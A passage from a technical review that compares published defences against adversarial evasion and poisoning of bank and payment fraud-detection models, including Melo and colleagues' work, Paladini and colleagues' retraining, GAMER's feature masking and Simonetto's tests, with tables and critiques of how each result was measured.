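The search chooses between these last two attacks only by fraud score, keeping whichever scores lower, even if a fraudster would never bother with a payment of 8. The financial case for adversarial training is therefore strongest when the disguise leaves the amount unchanged, as a card reset can, and a bank might benefit from excluding deep cuts to the amount when it attacks its training frauds.

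Catching a small fraud may be worth more than its face value. When a series of frauds begins with small payments, a bank that catches one of them can block the card before the large ones. In that case, w should include the payments that the block prevents, which might bring the threshold back down.

The pAUC also averages over all false positive rates up to 1%, whereas a bank runs its model at a single rate. The paper doesn't show where in that range the trained models lose their 4% to 7% of pAUC. The break-even formula works equally well with recall at the bank's own cut-off, which is a better measure for a bank that declines only 0.2% of payments.

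### How far the result reaches

These results all come from one private dataset, and no independent replication or follow-up experiment appears to be public as of December 2026. As of August 2026, Feedzai's page for the paper by Melo and colleagues linked to the paper and a talk, but not to code or data. The nearest public benchmark, FraudBench, didn't test adversarial training on boosted trees, so it neither confirms nor contradicts these results.

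The test attacks also come from the same family as the training attacks. Melo and colleagues write that their model generalises well "under new attacks in test", but those attacks use the same permitted changes and cost table as in training. Only the frauds and, in some comparisons, the budget are new.

It's hard to say how much this matters for card payments, but results from lending aren't encouraging. Niewzwaag and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on Lending Club data, and let the attacks change only fields that an applicant controls. Training on one gradient-based attack protected the models well against other gradient-based attacks but only weakly against random corruption of the inputs. They conclude that defences trained on a single attack appear more resilient than they would be in the real world.

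Retraining may have made the models harder to search without making them much harder to fool. Greedy search can miss attacks that need two changes at once, and the new trees may have made such cases more common. In their review of attacks on tabular models, Dyrmishi and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which take the specific defence into account. A bank could start by running random search with many more trials against the retrained model and checking whether it finds attacks that greedy search missed. Melo and colleagues list as future work other search algorithms and a comparison with attackers who have full access to the model.

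The test attacks apparently use the same blank card histories and estimated profiles as the training attacks, so some of the measured robustness could also depend on these. A bank could check this by inserting each of a few thousand attacked frauds into a real card's history and recomputing its features.

Melo and colleagues propose the most informative test, which is to find a dataset that certainly underwent an adversarial change and see how a model trained before the change would have performed after it. Their 20 weeks of data contain no known change of this kind. With such a dataset, a bank could train an undefended model and an adversarially trained one on the earlier payments and compare them on the later ones. Because real fraudsters would have chosen the disguises, the bank would no longer have to guess the adversarially trained model's score under attack or the share of frauds that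 score applies to.

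## Other defences tested on bank and payment data

Two other groups have tested defences on data from banks and payment companies. Unlike Melo and colleagues, one of them had data from a period when real fraudsters found a weakness and used it. Paladini and colleagues, in Milan, also retrain detectors on altered transactions. Tan, Zhao and colleagues, in *Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, instead leave the training payments unchanged and make the model depend less on features that fraudsters can easily change. They presented their system, GAMER, at a security conference in February 2026.

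### Disguised frauds made from honest transfers

Melo and colleagues take a known fraud and make it look more ordinary. Paladini and colleagues start with an honest bank transfer and turn it into a fraud:

1. Train the detector in the usual way.
2. Pick legitimate transfers at random from customers who have made at least three. Keep the amount and time, but change the recipient's account, the IP address, the network and the other connection details.
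3. Recompute the profile features from the customer's history and score the altered transfer. Discard it if the detector flags it.
4. Put the altered transfers that got through in place of the originals, label them "fraud" and train the detector again.

One example is a transfer of €3,100 from October 2014. The altered version has the same customer, amount and time, but the money goes to a Spanish account instead of an Italian one, the connection comes through a different network, and the transfer needs no confirmation by text message.

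The idea is that a careful thief can copy a customer's usual amounts and hours but still has to send the money to a different account. The program therefore doesn't need to search for a convincing amount, because the customer's own payments already provide one. It also doesn't need a cost table, and it works with any type of model. But it produces only near-perfect imitations of the customer, whereas Melo and colleagues' budgets also cover weaker ones.

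The Milan program can also create a series of frauds against the same customer. In the second fraud, each changed field has an even chance of keeping its value from the first. The program inserts the first fraud into the customer's history and temporarily treats it as legitimate, as a live system would after missing it, so the thief's account is no longer a new recipient. Melo and colleagues' pipeline does not capture this effect because it updates each fraud separately.

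### An attack that lasts through retraining

A missed fraud can help the attacker twice. The Milan detectors compute profiles from transactions they classify as legitimate, so a missed transfer immediately makes the thief's account look familiar. That transfer is also labelled "legitimate" in the data used for the next retraining. Corrupting a model through its training data is called poisoning.

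Paladini and colleagues simulated two months of attacks. The main dataset holds 475,767 transfers from 2014 and 2015, of which about 1% are frauds. Most of these frauds are artificial, but the researchers also used a batch of 627 transfers that includes real frauds. In each run, the attacker targets 30 customers and tests planned frauds on a surrogate model, as in the group's earlier evasion tests. If the surrogate rejects a fraud, the attacker lowers the amount until the fraud passes or is no longer worth committing.

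If the bank flags even one fraud, it protects that customer from then on. Otherwise the attacker waits for the bank to retrain, which it does every one or two weeks, and then tries larger amounts. A cautious attacker aims to raise the amounts by 75% each round and a greedy one by 175%, up to fixed limits.

The researchers don't report a run without retraining, so it is hard to tell how much of the theft depends on poisoning. Weekly and fortnightly retraining gave similar results, except for a neural network whose attacker had full knowledge of it. Unless the attacker had full knowledge, the missed frauds made up at most 0.024% of all transfers. The thief's account becoming more familiar may matter more than the wrong labels.

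The simulation also assumes that customers never complain. Against the weakest detector, an attacker with no inside knowledge stole an average of about €9,700 per targeted customer. Many customers would notice such a loss, and the bank would correct the labels. Card chargebacks also correct labels, so poisoning is probably less of a threat to card models than these results suggest.

### How much less the attacker stole

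The figures in the table are averages over the cautious, medium and greedy strategies, with retraining every two weeks. The last two columns show how the amount stolen changes when the attacker knows more.

| Detector | Stolen before, no knowledge | Stolen after, no knowledge | Change | Change, features known | Change, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €186,700 | €1,300 | −99% | −100% | −76% |
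| Random forest | €54,700 | €3,800 | −93% | −83% | −70% |
| Support vector machine | €290,800 | €25,000 | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| Logistic regression | €256,500 | €63,000 | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | €266,800 | €113,900 | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Active learning | €52,800 | €49,500 | −6% | −56% | −24% |

XGBoost benefited most and needed the smallest share of artificial frauds, at 10% of the frauds in its training data. The model had only 32 trees, each at most two levels deep. Even so, this result is the closest support from another group for Melo and colleagues' approach, because the experiment also used boosted trees, altered raw transactions and recomputed profiles.

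In Paladini and colleagues' detailed results, the defence reduced the amount stolen by 12.84% to 100% against attackers without full knowledge, with one exception. When a cautious attacker with no inside knowledge faced the active-learning detector, the amount stolen rose by 31.89%. The paper's introduction mistakenly reports this increase as a reduction, giving a range of 31.89% to 95.55% for attacks the defence didn't stop outright. Against a fully informed attacker, the reductions were 18.12% to 84.26%, as the introduction says.

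The increase may be due to chance. Paladini and colleagues also tested two filters that remove unusual records from the training data and found no consistent benefit. With these filters, the change in the average amount stolen ranged from −32% to +46%, and they attribute such swings to the random choice of victims. A change of about a third in either direction therefore means little. The near-total reductions for XGBoost are well outside that range.

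The active-learning detector did poorly even though it contains the same random forest that improved by 93% on its own. Its other half is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce ordinary records and flags those it reproduces badly. The autoencoder doesn't use labels, so it may have learned nothing from the artificial frauds. The researchers also gave this detector fewer artificial frauds than they gave the random forest alone.

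An attacker with full knowledge still gets every submitted fraud through, as in the earlier tests, but the defence leaves fewer profitable frauds that pass the attacker's own check. Against XGBoost, the average theft fell from about €424,000 to €102,000.

The defence is better at stopping the first fraud than the ones that follow. In one group of runs against the support vector machine, the amount stolen grew by an average of 256% a week with the defence and 83% without it, although the defence still reduced the total stolen by 68%. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial follow-up frauds are too general to capture what the attacker does after getting in.

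### More false alarms

The defence increased false positives by 13.37% to 82.72%, depending on the model. Without it, the detectors had false positive rates of 4.4% to 9.4%. At a rate of 5%, a bank gets 5,000 false alarms from 100,000 honest transfers, and the defence would add between 670 and 4,100. The upper figure is partly due to the researchers allowing any setting that produced up to twice as many false positives as before.

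Most of the models caught about as many ordinary frauds as before, but the Milan group let false positives rise. This is consistent with the 4% to 7% loss of recall on unattacked data that Melo and colleagues found, because they held the false positive rate fixed.

A model that flagged more transactions would have stopped some of the attacks even without training on artificial frauds. To measure how much the artificial frauds contributed, a bank could lower the ordinary model's cut-off until it raised as many false alarms as the model trained on them, then run the same attack. Paladini and colleagues don't report this comparison. A lower cut-off alone probably couldn't explain XGBoost's 99% reduction, but it might explain a good part of the smaller reductions.

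They also chose the share of artificial frauds using transactions from their own simulated attacks. The test attacker gave its frauds random recipients and connections, much as the defence does with its artificial frauds. The test therefore favours the defence in the same way as Melo and colleagues' test.

Standard adversarial training did much worse. It trained the neural network against the fast gradient sign method, which changes the engineered features directly. The amount stolen fell by 4% when the attacker knew the features and by 6% when the attacker knew everything, but rose by 13% when the attacker did not know the features. All three changes are small enough to be due to chance.

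*AdvBench* (Biarese, 2023), by a student in the same group, suggests one reason. It adapted four gradient-based attacks to bank transfers. Unless the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, these attacks yielded far less money than attacks that relied on a surrogate's decisions. A bank that trains only against gradient attacks may therefore be preparing for the weaker type of attack.

### GAMER and the cost of faking a feature

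Tan and colleagues assume that faking a feature costs the fraudster money and helps only if the model uses that feature. On the payment platform they worked with, an account about six months old cost fraudsters around $42, twice the price of a new one. If the model sometimes ignored account age, fraudsters would waste some of that money.

Suppose faking a feature costs C and brings a gain of G when the model uses it. If the model uses the feature with probability p, the expected gain is pG. Faking stops being profitable when this is no more than C, so GAMER sets

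$$p = \min\left(1, \frac{C}{G}\right).$$

The detector always uses a feature that costs a fraudster more to fake than faking it can earn. It uses each of the other features with probability p, set as high as possible without making faking profitable, because a lower p would throw away useful information.

For the test on real payments, security experts at the company divided 302 features into three groups by how hard they are to fake. They set the profit from a successful evasion at $100 and the costs for the three groups at $81, $72.25 and $42.25. For the most expensive group, G is $90, so p is 81/90, or 0.9. A fraudster who pays $81 to fake such a feature has a 90% chance of gaining $90, so the average gain of $81 only covers the cost. For the other two groups, p is 0.85 and 0.65.

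The $90 comes from a formula that Tan and colleagues use in their simulations, the square root of 100 × 81. They reason that the gain should be the $100 multiplied by the chance that the feature is in use. But the equation for p already includes that chance, so it seems to be counted twice. With a gain of $100, p would be 0.81. This may not matter much, since in their simulations the detector performed about as well with a range of other gains.

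GAMER uses two models. The full model trains on every feature, while the masked model trains with features randomly hidden according to their probabilities. For LightGBM, the program trains many models, each with a different mask, and averages them. Each new payment then goes through these steps:

1. Both models score the payment.
2. If the full model calls it fraud, GAMER flags it.
3. If the full model accepts it and the two scores are close, GAMER accepts it.
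4. If the full model accepts it but the scores differ by more than a threshold, the masked model decides.

The threshold comes from the differences between the two models on the training data. At the common 5% significance level, which Tan and colleagues give as an example, about one ordinary payment in 20 exceeds it. The masked model can add alerts but never cancel one, so GAMER catches at least as much fraud as the full model alone. Any drop in its performance on clean data must come from extra false alarms. Tan and colleagues don't report false positive rates, and this omission matters to a fraud team that can flag only 0.5% of payments.

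### Results during a real wave of attacks

The company's payments were transfers between businesses. Of roughly 110,000 payments a day, 200 to 300 drew customer complaints, which served as fraud labels. Training used payments from 7 October to 26 November 2022, and the test ran from 28 November 2022 to 28 January 2023. After 1 January, a wave of attacks doubled the company's loss rate for the month. Its risk analysts concluded that fraudsters had found flaws in the detector and changed their transactions to exploit them.

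This is close to the test that Melo and colleagues proposed. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). PGD, or projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the model's inputs in the direction that increases its error while keeping them within a small box. The CW attack searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify an input. The model for the IEEE-CIS columns is a small neural network.

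| Training | IEEE-CIS, no attack | IEEE-CIS, Square Attack | Real payments, TabNet | Real payments, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.830 | 0.045 | 0.550 | 0.534 |
| Adversarial, PGD | 0.601 | 0.468 | 0.544 | Not tested |
| Adversarial, CW | 0.609 | 0.414 | 0.583 | Not tested |
| GAMER | 0.801 | 0.731 | 0.683 | 0.666 |

On the real payments, GAMER raised F1 by 24.2% with TabNet and 24.7% with LightGBM. The average improvement of 67.5% reported in the abstract comes from a day-by-day comparison with LightGBM.

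The two kinds of figure can differ a lot because the percentage gain can be very large on days when the ordinary model's F1 is low. If F1 rises from 0.70 to 0.72 on a quiet day and from 0.25 to 0.62 during an attack, the gains are 3% and 148%, an average of 75%. But the average F1 rises only from 0.475 to 0.67, or 41%. Pooling all the payments before calculating F1 changes the result again, because days with more frauds and alerts count for more. Tan and colleagues don't say how they averaged the days, but the ordinary model's performance did collapse in January, so averaging daily percentage gains is the likely explanation for the difference.

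The 67.5% also compares GAMER with its own full model, not with an adversarially trained one. The pooled 24.7% is the better summary of the two months. Neither figure may hold on live payments, because the researchers trained on two honest payments for every fraud, whereas live traffic has several hundred. They also don't say whether they rebalanced the test payments.

Some of the gain may also have little to do with the costs, because hiding random features and averaging many models can help a detector cope with any change in its data. On public data, Tan and colleagues compared GAMER with a version that used every feature half the time, whatever its cost. Using the costs improved F1 by up to 16.43% on IEEE-CIS but by no more than 1.73% on the anonymised European card payments. Tan and colleagues don't report this comparison for the real payments.

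The GAMER paper reports the only deployment figures in this literature on how real fraudsters responded to such a defence. It estimates that GAMER raised fraudsters' costs by about 20% and reduced daily attack attempts by 10% to 20%. Regulatory data showed attackers moving to other payment platforms, which benefits the company more than everyone else. The paper doesn't explain how the company measured these effects or ruled out other causes.

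### Is adversarial training only a local remedy?

Tan and colleagues argue that adversarial training protects a model only near its training examples, while fraudsters can change features by any amount. Their evidence is weak. Their adversarial training moved each normalised input by at most 50/255, or about 0.2, so it never included anything like a new card. They left the LightGBM entries blank because gradient-based methods don't suit trees, but Melo and colleagues' search needs no gradient. The comparison therefore doesn't test training on raw-field attacks with propagation.

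Even within feature space, the results don't show adversarially trained models failing badly against perturbations outside the box. Tan and colleagues tested the models with a "cost-aware" attack that gives each feature a random cost of roughly 1 to 31. The algorithm as printed multiplies each feature's step by its cost and then divides by the same cost, so the costs cancel out. Every feature can then move by the same distance, the budget divided by the sum of all the costs.

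On IEEE-CIS, moving all 173 features by 1 costs about 2,770, so the largest budget, 100, moves each by only 0.04, well inside the box. On the European card data, moving all 30 features by 1 costs about 480, so a budget of 500 moves each by about 1, five times the size of the box. As the budget on the European data rose from 100 to 500, the PGD-trained network's F1 fell less than GAMER's (from 0.747 to 0.696, against 0.940 to 0.869), but GAMER was clearly better at every budget.

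Its main weakness is poor performance without any attack, with a score of only 0.601 on IEEE-CIS. This is unsurprising, since its training included combinations of features that no payment could produce. Melo and colleagues found a much smaller drop in performance on clean data, which suggests that training against realistic attacks reduces that performance less, although the two experiments use different models, data and measures.

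The baselines also leave out the budget-based training of Kireev and colleagues, which Tan and colleagues cite.

Results from another bank show how much a baseline can depend on the network. In *Enhancing Machine Learning Robustness for Critical Industrial Systems*, Simonetto (2024) tested adversarial training on 1.09 million records from BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. The training used PGD, and the test attack had to respect rules for valid records. The table shows the percentage of records in the "rejected" class that each network classified correctly.

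| Network | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 74.3 | 43.3 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| STG | 73.4 | 73.0 | 77.5 | 77.4 |
| VIME | 73.9 | 8.1 | 72.7 | 1.2 |
| TabNet | 78.3 | 26.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| TabTransformer | 23.6 | 19.2 | 13.6 | 10.5 |

Adversarial training removed almost all of the damage from attacks on RLN and barely changed a measure of its overall performance on clean data, but it made TabNet unusable. On a phishing dataset, however, it raised TabNet's accuracy under attack from 11.0% to 91.8%. A single poor TabNet result, such as the one on Tan and colleagues' real payment data, is therefore weak evidence against adversarial training in general.

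Simonetto makes the opposite claim, that only defences based on adversarial training are reliable against evasion. The bank results hardly support that either, since adversarial training made only two of the five networks do better under attack. Adding synthetic records to the training helped two of the others but made STG much worse. None of the five was a boosted-tree model.

Zeng and colleagues found that adversarial training also helped on the three FraudBench datasets that have rules. Niewzwaag and colleagues report that their higher-capacity lending models lost little performance on clean data when the test attack resembled the training attack. Tan and colleagues are right that this resemblance matters.

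GAMER doesn't require a list of possible attacks, but it assumes that fraudsters fake each feature separately. That may be reasonable for a company's registered capital or the age of an account, but not for card profiles, where one change can alter many features. Suppose that reducing a payment changes ten sums and z-scores, and that the masked model uses each with probability 0.65. The chance that it ignores all ten is 0.35¹⁰, or about one in 36,000. GAMER also counts the cost of ten changes when the fraudster makes only one. A bank could fix both problems by assigning a single cost to each raw field and masking all the features that depend on it together, but masking everything that depends on the card would remove most of the useful history.

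### Comparing the defences

| Method | Where it makes changes | Does it recompute history? | Cost on clean data | Evidence from real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Raw fields of known frauds | Partly; it estimates time shifts and gives reset cards a blank history | 4% to 7% of pAUC | Real frauds, but simulated disguises |
| Paladini and colleagues | Raw fields of honest transfers | Yes, including earlier artificial frauds | False positives up 13% to 83% | None; simulated attacks |
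| PGD training, as tested by Tan and colleagues | Model inputs, within a small box | No | F1 from 0.830 to 0.601 on IEEE-CIS | No gain with TabNet over the two months |
| GAMER | None; it hides features at random | No | F1 from 0.830 to 0.801 on IEEE-CIS | F1 up about 24% over two months that included the January 2023 wave |
| PGD training, as tested by Simonetto | Model inputs | No | Almost none for RLN; TabNet failed | None; simulated attacks on real bank data |

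The losses in performance on clean data aren't comparable, since each row uses a different measure or dataset. GAMER has the best evidence from real attacks, and the Milan defence has the most realistic training examples.

A bank could also combine them by replacing GAMER's masked second model with one trained on raw-field attacks, while the ordinary model still makes most of the decisions. This would limit the loss on ordinary fraud, but the bank would have to check how many false alarms the second model adds and whether the two models disagree on disguised frauds often enough to trigger the second one. The company's payments from the winter of 2022 to 2023 would be good data for testing this, if the raw transactions behind the 302 features still exist.
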